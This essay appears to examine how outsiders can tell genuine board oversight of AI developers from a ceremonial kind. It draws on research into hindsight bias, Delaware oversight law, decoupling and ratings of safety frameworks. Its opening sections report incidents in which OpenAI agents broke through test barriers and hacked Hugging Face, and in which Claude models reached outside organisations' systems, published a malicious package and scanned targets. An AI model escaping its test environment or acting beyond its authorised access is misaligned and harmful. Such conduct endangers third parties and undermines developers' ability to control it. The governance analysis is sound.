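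The New York Times made a more damaging allegation in an article that also ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. If this is accurate, a general warning did reach senior management, who put the schedule first. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had complained about security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

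OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but recognises that it needs to improve faster. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article.

### What did the Safety and Security Committee know?

The SSC was involved by July 24, when an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). In September, after OpenAI published its technical report, Not For Private Gain still could not tell whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures or had any part in the decisions that preceded the attack. It urged OpenAI to disclose how the company had kept the committee informed and what the committee had done in response.

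There is some reason to suspect that the warnings did not reach any director. 杨 reported that, according to employees who spoke to the Times, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and Sam Altman was not deeply involved. Altman is the only member of management on the board, so a warning could stop with Brockman or Stuckey unless someone told the directors. If that happened, the SSC chair's right to see what the directors see would not have helped. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, who might have looked for the warnings.

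Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, called for replacing OpenAI's management and argued that the board should be liable if it does nothing. That liability would not depend on what the directors knew in June, because they certainly know now. Blaming them for the attack itself would require evidence about what they knew then, or about what they should have arranged to find out.

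The outside assessment that OpenAI commissioned from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, cannot fill this gap. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and all the early alerts came before that. OpenAI has since dismissed two researchers who worked on its own investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two sides dispute the reasons.

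Government inquiries may uncover more. Nguyen and colleagues listed federal inquiries by a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission. State attorneys general are also investigating the incident, both as a group and separately in Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Investigators with subpoena power can demand emails and committee papers, which would show when the directors learned of each warning. Nguyen and colleagues worry that the inquiries will focus on why the models misbehaved, in which case nobody may ask for those records.

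### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own tests two days later, on July 23, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Staff reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and on July 30 the company announced that three Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. One model reached a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

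Unlike the agents at OpenAI, which had broken through barriers, Anthropic's models had been given internet access by mistake. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without it, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the access on. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information. The company suspended all cybersecurity tests that might reach the public internet.

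Anthropic's incidents appear less severe than OpenAI's, but they went unnoticed for longer. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that they dated back to April and that two of the three victims did not know about them until Anthropic got in touch. In September the company disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Anthropic's count rose because the company looked for incidents. Someone comparing the two developers on July 22 would have counted one incident at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, even though Anthropic's models had been inside other organisations' systems months earlier.

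Anthropic seems to have failed more at detecting incidents than at escalating them. Its directors could not have responded to incidents that staff had not noticed, but they could have asked beforehand how the company would find out if a model left its test environment, and whether anyone was reading the records.

### Judging directors by a near miss

Outsiders can learn more about a board from a near miss than from a clean record, because a near miss reveals facts that call for a change. The incident alone is fairly weak evidence, since AI agents could also escape at a company whose board exercises real oversight. The useful evidence is whether the warnings reached the directors, how quickly, and what the directors changed.

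If no warning reached the SSC before July 19, its oversight would have been ceremonial in effect during those weeks, however willing its members were to act. Better reporting would fix this, though the members would bear some responsibility, since a committee can decide in advance which events it must hear about. If instead the committee knew about the July 5 takeover and let the tests restart without asking for more, that would suggest unwillingness or poor judgement, which better reporting would not fix.

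Whether a response is fast enough depends on how fast the harm can develop. The restart and the break-in were only four days apart, so a committee that waited for its next scheduled meeting would probably have been too late. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. That is sensible for the people on call, who can act much faster than directors. OpenAI's new escalation protocol also covers which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond and who can approve a restart, but none of its four parts mentions telling the directors.

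Changes made before the public knows about a problem are much better evidence of genuine board oversight than changes made afterwards. Once an attack is in the news and attorneys general are asking questions, almost any company will tighten its rules. If 95 in 100 companies with genuine boards would do so, and 85 in 100 with ceremonial ones, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. If 40 in 100 genuine boards would respond to a private alert by ordering a halt that management did not want, and 4 in 100 ceremonial boards would, the ratio is 10. These numbers are invented, but a large difference between the two ratios is plausible.

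After July 21, OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release, held back its largest planned run and moved staff to safety work. These sacrifices are decent evidence that the company can respond to a public failure, but much weaker evidence about the SSC, whose part in those decisions is unknown. Minutes dated before July 7 showing that the committee had heard about the alerts and demanded something in response would be stronger evidence of its oversight than all the reforms announced in August.

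## Why are judgements made after a disaster unreliable?

If an AI model contributes to a catastrophe, outsiders will then have plenty of evidence about the developer's board. Investigators will collect minutes, emails and test results, and directors will testify. But everyone who reads that material will already know that the catastrophe happened, and this knowledge distorts judgement in two ways.

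Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Suppose a board approves a release after experts put the chance of serious misuse at 1 in 1,000. If serious misuse follows and people die, an observer with hindsight bias will think the experts should have seen a much larger risk. An observer with outcome bias may accept the estimate and still call the approval reckless because people died. A record of the experts' reasoning might persuade the first observer that the estimate was reasonable, but it would not change the mind of the second, who already accepts the estimate.

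### Knowing the ending changes what seems foreseeable

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as true. On average, students who had not been told an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

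In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who had read an ending rated it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, although most of the reported endings were false. Learning an ending roughly doubled the odds that students assigned to it. When Fischhoff told another group to answer as if they did not know the ending, the average gap was still 9.2 points. A further group had to guess the answers of students who did not know the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. Anyone judging a director after a disaster has a similar task to this last group, because they must work out how things looked to someone else at the time.

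The students also rated how relevant each fact in the story had been. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.8 out of 7, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Knowing the outcome also changes how relevant a warning seems. To judge the OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the alert of June 27, one would need to know how many similar alerts they had seen that month and how many had turned out to be harmless.

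Later research mostly confirms hindsight bias but suggests it is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. This means a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, and called the effect small. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, so their average may overstate the bias in judging a real disaster. Only 12 of their 95 studies were unpublished, which could inflate the average further.

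Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's own work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success (890 participants, d = 0.60) and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The failures are a reason not to rely on any one version of the experiment, but they don't outweigh 95 other studies.

### A small shift can reverse a verdict

A modest bias can seriously distort a judgement that depends on a threshold. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked 76 Stanford students about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator there through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. The precaution was worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%.

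Some students followed a planning hearing held before the winter. Others followed a trial held after a flood had damaged a bakery, and were told to consider only what the city could have known when it decided not to hire an operator. The same witnesses gave essentially the same testimony in both. Of the students at the hearing, 24% would have hired the operator, but 57% of those at the trial found that the city should have done so.

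The probabilities behind these verdicts were close. Going by the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report, students at the hearing put the yearly chance of a flood at about 9%, and those at the trial put it at about 13%. These averages happened to fall on either side of the 10% line. Some students may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number to fit it, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge, and undergraduates judging alone are not a jury. But safety frameworks also use thresholds, so a reader whose view of the risk had changed only a little could judge a test result safely below the line before a release and clearly above it afterwards.

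Professional judges are not immune. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a prisoner whom a court had penalised for bringing a claim he knew to be hopeless, and learned how his appeal had supposedly ended. They then had to say which of three results had been the most likely, given the facts of the case. Guthrie (2007), in *Misjudging*, gives the full figures:

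| Result the judges had learned | Thought "penalty upheld" most likely | Thought "penalty overturned" most likely | Thought "lighter penalty" most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty upheld | 81.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Penalty overturned | 27.8% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| Lighter penalty | 40.4% | 21.1% | 38.6% |

If the supposed result had made no difference, the shares of judges who picked the result they had been told would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 172%.

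Judges seem to resist hindsight bias better when settled rules guide them. In later experiments on police searches, they ruled much the same way whether or not they knew what the search had found, perhaps because they were applying case law rather than estimating a probability.

### Good decisions with bad results

Researchers have to hold the probabilities fixed to isolate outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 undergraduates rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the 8% risk in both cases, so they learned nothing new about the physician's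 reasoning from his patient's death.

Across seven such pairs, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. The true effect is probably larger, because each student saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people who each saw only one version, as observers of a real disaster do. The effect was between d = 0.77 and d = 1.1, at least twice the average for hindsight bias. It was still d = 0.64 among participants who said outcomes should not count.

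Outcome bias also leads people to judge lucky decision-makers too favourably, as near-miss experiments with spacecraft managers found. If a board approves a dangerous model on thin evidence and no disaster follows, the board may look decisive.

### Warning people about the bias rarely helps

Kamin and Rachlinski ran a second version of the trial in which the judge reminded participants that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, with 56.0% finding the city liable, compared with 57.7% without the reminder. They also reviewed earlier studies, in which urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers and alerting them to hindsight bias had all failed. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was about as large in studies designed to reduce it as in other studies.

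Requiring people to give reasons why other outcomes might have occurred seems more promising. Participants had to do this in the experiments that reduced the bias, and merely inviting them to imagine other outcomes may not be enough. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about jury instructions and calls one promising. Only hiding the outcome from whoever is judging would remove the bias completely, but a court can hardly conceal that an accident took place.

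Reforms made after an accident can also distort judgements of what came before it. Guthrie describes a study in which Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave Ohio judges the case of a man burned while pouring petrol from a can. No judge who read only the basic facts held the manufacturer liable. Among judges who also read that it had later sent customers a warning and recall letter, 25% did, although a court had ruled the letter inadmissible. American courts don't allow such evidence as proof of fault because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix problems. Critics of OpenAI could make the same mistake if they treat its August reforms as proof that its earlier arrangements were negligent. The reforms show what the company learned from the attack, but they don't establish that it should have known those things in June.

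### How corporate law tries to avoid hindsight

Delaware's courts protect directors from hindsight mainly by declining to judge whether a decision was wise, however badly it turned out. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The court will review the decision itself only if a stockholder overcomes this presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in gathering information. Since 1986 Delaware has also let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. Directors therefore rarely pay damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith.

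The business judgment rule covers decisions, but directors may make no decision about a danger because nobody told them about it. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the duty from *Caremark* in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously fail to monitor it. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, which in practice means that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so a poor system alone is not enough for liability.

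In *Citigroup* (2009), the bank had lost billions of dollars on investments tied to risky mortgages, and stockholders argued that its directors had ignored public signs of trouble in the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims because Citigroup had a risk committee and a reporting system, and failing to foresee the extent of a business risk was not bad faith. He thought it "almost impossible" for a court to determine in hindsight whether directors had evaluated risk properly.

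Ten years later, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors heard about them. Blue Bell argued that it had to follow food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream.

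In its 2021 *Boeing* ruling, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, applied the same reasoning after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court let the claim proceed.

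In both cases the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, because the directors asked for dismissal before any trial. Both cases then settled, so no court found that the directors had acted in bad faith. But the rulings show how a court can limit the influence of hindsight. Before anyone fell ill, someone could have checked whether Blue Bell's board had a way of hearing about listeria, and the answer would have been the same.

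Hindsight still affects these judgements in two ways. Stockholders rarely sue over a missing safety committee unless something has gone wrong, so courts don't see the boards that were equally careless but luckier. Judges also decide after the event which risk was central to the company. Contamination is an obvious candidate for an ice cream maker, but an AI developer faces several very different dangers, and whichever one causes a disaster will probably look like the one its directors should have put first.

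### Passing the legal test proves little

Avoiding hindsight in this way sets a very low bar. Suppose 99 in 100 boards with genuine oversight would survive a *Caremark* claim, and so would 90 in 100 ceremonial ones. These figures are invented, but a high pass rate for ceremonial boards is plausible because they have meetings and reports by definition, and a reporting system consists mostly of those. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it is very weak evidence of genuine oversight and shows only that a board isn't among the worst. Failing has a ratio of 0.1, which would raise serious questions about a board by lowering an even chance that its oversight is genuine to about 9%.

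OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both satisfy the first part of the test, since each has a board committee for safety. The second part is now a greater legal risk for OpenAI's directors, because they know that warnings didn't reach the right people before the Hugging Face attack. If they knowingly failed to fix that problem and a worse incident followed, a plaintiff would have a much stronger case than anyone has over the attack itself.

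Delaware's judges have mostly applied *Caremark* to breaches of the law, including safety law, and have resisted extending it to ordinary business risk. That once made it hard to apply to catastrophic risk from AI models, because few laws dealt with that risk. In 2025, a California statute, SB 53, required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Directors who knowingly let their company ignore its framework might therefore be tolerating a breach of the law, which courts treat far more severely than a poor business decision.

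Oversight claims almost never reach a verdict. In July 2025, current and former directors and officers of Meta went on trial in Delaware over the company's handling of users' privacy. The parties settled on the second day, so the judge never ruled on what the board had known.

In March 2025, Delaware also changed its law so that stockholders can generally inspect only a company's formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. Stockholders who suspect wrongdoing often inspect records before they sue, and in the *Boeing* case they obtained more than 600,000 pages. Under the new law, they usually can't get emails unless the company has failed to keep the formal records. Directors can still get into trouble over blank minutes, as they did at Blue Bell. But if the minutes record a dutiful discussion of safety, stockholders will now find it harder to learn whether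 the discussion had any effect.

### Disasters still provide evidence

The objection that all this caution goes too far is largely right. Hindsight makes people weigh the evidence badly, but the evidence can still be good. Few outsiders would have seen Boeing's board papers if two aircraft had not crashed, and inquiries regularly uncover facts that no earlier scrutiny would have revealed.

Even the bare outcome has some value as evidence. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) argues that courts are too quick to exclude it, because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. For Wittlin, an outcome's relevance depends on a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one side's account makes the outcome than the other side's does. In the paper's main example, a police officer shot a driver who turned out to be unarmed, and said that the man had reached quickly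 into his coat as if for a weapon. A majority of the appeal judges thought the fact that he was unarmed was irrelevant, since the officer could not have known it. The dissenters thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

The dissenters' reasoning applies to directors too. If directors say nobody warned them about a danger and it then kills people, the deaths make it somewhat more likely that warnings existed. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, adds that it is most reasonable when defendants were in a position to know about the risk and now have a reason not to be forthcoming. Most executives and directors would fit that description after a catastrophe.

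A catastrophe is evidence about the quality of oversight, but it is hard to judge how strong that evidence is. Under the invented rates used earlier for genuine and ceremonial boards, a catastrophe lowers the probability that oversight is genuine from 50% to 20%. Many people would lower it much further. Guthrie and colleagues gave judges a problem about a warehouse accident in which the figures implied only about an 8% chance that the company had been negligent. Around 40% of the judges put the chance above 75%.

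Documents can be stronger evidence about oversight than the catastrophe itself. Suppose investigators find minutes from before the event in which a safety committee ordered a halt that management did not want. If the invented ratio of 10 for such a halt holds even at companies where a catastrophe followed, the odds that oversight was genuine rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71%. Outsiders would then have more reason to believe the board's oversight was genuine than they had before the disaster, because they could finally see something it did. Minutes showing that the committee let work continue despite the same danger would lower the odds.

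After a disaster, investigators naturally search for warnings about the thing that happened. A committee that received 40 serious warnings in two years and acted on 39 of them will look terrible if the inquiry publishes only the one it didn't act on. Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that much of the inspiration for the early experiments came from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed an American commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. An inquiry into an AI developer should request every serious warning from the period, including those about dangers that never materialised. It should also find out what rival companies did with similar warnings, since an omission that every developer made is weak evidence about any one board.

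Investigators should also give more weight to dated records than to memories. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results were, such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A director who testifies after a catastrophe that they were worried all along may be sincere but wrong. An email from the week before the release would be much better evidence.

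## When do process indicators separate real oversight from its appearance?

Outsiders rarely read a company's internal emails unless there has been a disaster or a lawsuit. Until then, they mostly judge a board by process indicators, such as committee charters, meeting schedules and published policies. Companies that only want to look responsible will set these up, as will companies that want real oversight, because they cost little and investors, courts and journalists expect them. Researchers have counted how often companies in other industries adopt such arrangements and then leave them unused.

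### Why organisations adopt procedures they don't use

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, positions and written policies, from what its staff do every day. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures for legitimacy, whereas most scholars had thought the purpose was to coordinate complicated work. Laws, professions and public opinion create an idea of what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. An organisation with these things attracts money and trust whether or not they do any good. They also help it answer a charge of negligence, as a board's reporting system does under the *Caremark* duty.

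Official procedures often get in the way of the work. An organisation can then keep the procedures on paper while its staff do what the job seems to require, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also has to avoid inspecting the work closely, because that would expose the gap between the two. In their account, American schools were careful about teachers' credentials and the classification of pupils but played down measures of what pupils had learned.

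A safety committee could become ceremonial without anyone lying, because people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs and politely overlook signs that they are not. This could happen if the committee's members trusted managers to bring them anything serious, while the managers trusted the members to ask.

Meyer and Rowan linked decoupling to work whose results are hard to appraise. An education, for example, is much harder to inspect than a car. Catastrophe prevention is even harder to appraise, because years without a catastrophe show so little about whether it is working. Their paper offered a theory with illustrations but did not measure how common decoupling is. It also gives a reason not to dismiss a company for weak paperwork, since committed staff often make things work informally.

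### Plans that companies announced and never used

In the 1980s, investors were pressing large American companies to tie chief executives' pay to performance. Many companies announced long-term incentive plans, which promised executives shares or cash if the company met targets over several years. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), James Westphal and Edward Zajac examined 408 companies and found 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. In 102 cases the company never granted anything under the plan.

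Share prices rose anyway. The table shows the average rise relative to comparable shares over the two days around the announcement. It also gives separate figures for companies that justified the plan as a way to align the chief executive's interests with the stockholders'.

| | Plan used | Plan never used |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% (95 plans) | 2.13% (102 plans) |
| With that justification | 2.15% (44) | 2.83% (53) |
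| Without it | 1.44% (51) | 1.37% (49) |

We can estimate a likelihood ratio from these counts instead of assuming one. The justification accompanied 46% of the plans that companies used and 52% of those they didn't, so its likelihood ratio as a sign of a real plan is about 0.9, which is indistinguishable from 1 with so few plans. Yet among unused plans, share prices rose twice as much when the plan came with the justification.

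Unused plans also seem to have reduced pressure for other reforms. In the years after a company adopted one, its odds of taking the job of board chair away from its chief executive were less than half those of a company with no plan. Plans that companies did use had at least as large an effect, so investors may have wanted only one of the two reforms, but investors in companies with unused plans got neither. A safety committee that looks good on paper but does nothing could do similar harm by persuading critics to stop asking for something better.

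Westphal and Zajac then studied share buybacks in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001). A buyback plan authorises a company to buy its own shares, which usually pleases stockholders, but does not oblige it to buy any. Among the 412 large companies studied, those with a plan in force bought an average of only 9% of the available shares each year. They bought less where the chief executive had more power over the board, for example because most directors had joined after the chief executive did. The effect was small. Companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average bought about 0.4 percentage points less a year. Companies also bought less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had not followed through, which suggests that directors learn from each other how little a plan commits them to.

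Investors were slow to notice when companies did not carry out the buyback plans they announced. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) summarises the pair's later study of 860 plans announced between 1980 and 1994. The market reacted more favourably to new plans over those years, even as companies carried out less of what they had announced.

However, an unfinished buyback is not necessarily a broken promise. CFA Institute (2016) and SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015) both describe a more innocent theory, in which a company that investors have neglected announces a buyback to draw attention to its shares, then has no reason to buy if the price rises to what managers think is fair. A study of more than 7,600 buyback programmes, reported by the University of Illinois News Bureau, found that companies in financial distress were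 less likely to follow through. Its co-author Ikenberry thought deception was the exception, but worried about "cheap talk" from struggling companies.

A board may never have used its power to halt an AI model's release because the company never built a model that needed halting. Counting unused powers would therefore be a poor way to identify ceremonial boards.

### Goodhart's law

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), found that an indicator can become less reliable as more companies adopt it. Companies that adopted incentive plans early were more likely to be serious about them, and later adopters were more likely to be seeking legitimacy. An investor who learned to trust such plans from the first few companies would have trusted the later ones too much.

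Goodhart's law applies to process indicators of board oversight. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When outsiders start rewarding a sign of genuine oversight, ceremonial boards copy it, while genuine boards change little because many of them already show it. The sign becomes more probable under ceremonial oversight, so its likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

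Auditors can catch a company that skips its own oversight procedures, but confirming that directors received every required report doesn't show whether any of them would have acted on it. The accounting scholar Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't assess the work itself, so they assess the systems managers use to control it. Organisations respond by making those systems easier to audit, with more documents and clearer charts of who is responsible for what, but the work may not improve. Power's argument is sweeping and hard to test.

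### Rating AI safety frameworks

Several groups now rate AI developers, and some of the ratings cover boards. For the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed serious risks for decades.

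One criterion was whether the board has a risk committee. OpenAI scored 90% because its framework lets the SSC see the company's processes and lets the board reverse a decision. The South Korean internet company Naver also scored 90%, for a clause that leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. Anthropic scored 25%. Its policy required the board to approve changes and receive reports but did not name a committee. The other nine developers scored 10% or less.

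Anthropic's low score shows how much a score depends on which document the raters read. By the time of its 2026 prospectus, the company's board had a safety and risk committee. The study also gave Anthropic 75% on a separate criterion for oversight from outside the board, because the company's policy provides for sharing its risk reports with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Naver's high score is odder, because the company got 10% for its arrangements for reporting risks to senior management and the board. On paper its directors make the final decision, but Naver explains little about how they would get the information they need to make it. The study also found that developers outside the five leading ones had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation it offers is that a company far from building a dangerous model can easily make ambitious promises because it doesn't expect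 to have to keep them.

OpenAI's score may well have been an accurate reading of its framework, but seven months later it didn't help outsiders find out whether anyone had told the SSC about the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. They scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it or whether the process it describes is any good. A company with strong practices and thin documents could score below one with weak practices and detailed documents, and outsiders can't tell these cases apart without an independent audit.

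Even an audit may not show whether oversight is real. Anthropic scored 75% for promising outside reviews about once a year, but its policy limited them to whether staff had followed the procedures, not whether the procedures had worked. This limit is very close to what Power complained about.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its AI Safety Index the same month. The index uses more than 30 indicators and includes evidence beyond the frameworks, such as published safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI received its highest overall grade, a C+. It ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI's study puts Meta ahead, 21% to 20%. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The raters measure different things, so they may disagree without any of them being mistaken. None of them can observe how directors would respond to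 bad news.

### The case for rating frameworks anyway

Defenders of ratings can point to benefits that don't depend on a score measuring a board's conduct. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, argued that grades would reveal gaps, help the public recognise when companies exaggerate their safety efforts, and let regulators practise a skill they may soon need. They also hoped that companies would compete for good grades. One method they proposed for applying the rubric was an audit with access to confidential documents and key staff, which would go well beyond reading the published framework.

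Comparisons can also make it harder for a developer to argue that a commitment is impractical when a rival has already made it. A company that adopted the best clause any developer has written for each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that developers could do much better. Goodhart's law is a reason for caution, because a competent lawyer could assemble those clauses in a few weeks without changing anything else at the company.

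Whether companies improve their conduct in response to grades is therefore crucial, but the evidence that they do is thin. The SaferAI study cites four works as support, but one, presumably cited in error, is a survey of Nigerian teenagers' knowledge of contraception.

The better argument for written commitments is that they give outsiders something to enforce. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fine is small next to the revenue from a major release, but it makes an empty promise slightly riskier to publish and gives investigators a reason to ask for records.

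Ratings are also useful for detecting weakened commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" had been changed to say that the company "may" do so. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that oversaw its implementation, and the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Weaker text does not prove that a company's practice has weakened, because companies sometimes simplify a document while strengthening what they do. But weakening a promise does not improve a company's reputation, so a weaker promise is more believable than a stronger one.

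### Putting numbers on a sign

The invented figures below show how much two signs can differ as evidence. Each row starts from an even chance that oversight is genuine.

| Observation | If genuine | If ceremonial | Likelihood ratio | Probability of genuine oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee meets every quarter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Committee misses a quarter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 17% |
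| Committee initiates a delay | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| Committee never initiates a delay | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Committee initiates a delay, after companies have learned to stage them | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 56% |

Failing to meet quarterly is quite strong evidence against a board, but meeting quarterly is almost no evidence in its favour. Many process indicators are similar, in that they can help rule out boards that don't bother with appearances but can't identify good ones. A checklist is still useful for that purpose, as long as nobody treats a full set of ticks as evidence of good oversight. Some indicators may be better at distinguishing good boards from bad ones, and studies of banks suggest that the standing of the chief risk officer is one of them.

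The last row is an example of Goodhart's law. A delay is evidence of real oversight only while ceremonial boards don't copy it, so its value as evidence depends on what would stop them from doing so. An indicator is more likely to stay informative if it is harder to fake than to do, if it depends on the facts, if outsiders can verify it, and if the company can't choose which instances to reveal.

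### Costs that only a pretender minds

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how costs can keep a signal reliable. In his example, able workers produce 2 units of output and others produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A year of education costs an able worker half a unit and anyone else a whole unit. If employers pay 2 to people with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else, able workers enrol because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the others stay out because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Education then identifies the able workers, even though it doesn't raise their output in this model.

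An indicator can separate real oversight from its appearance if it costs more for boards that only want to look careful. A high cost for every board isn't enough. Postponing a launch loses a company the same revenue whatever its board is like, so a delay can separate boards only by what they get in return. Suppose a month's delay costs $200 million and improves the company's reputation by $50 million. A board that values the extra safety at $300 million gains $150 million overall, but a board that cares only about reputation loses $150 million, so it won't delay. If the model wasn't ready anyway and the delay costs only $20 million, both boards will announce one. Outsiders therefore need to know what the company gave up before they can interpret a delay.

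The theory of buybacks described by SMU makes a similar distinction. A neglected company can gain from the announcement alone, but a popular one already has investors' attention and has to buy back shares before they believe it.

### Signs that depend on the facts

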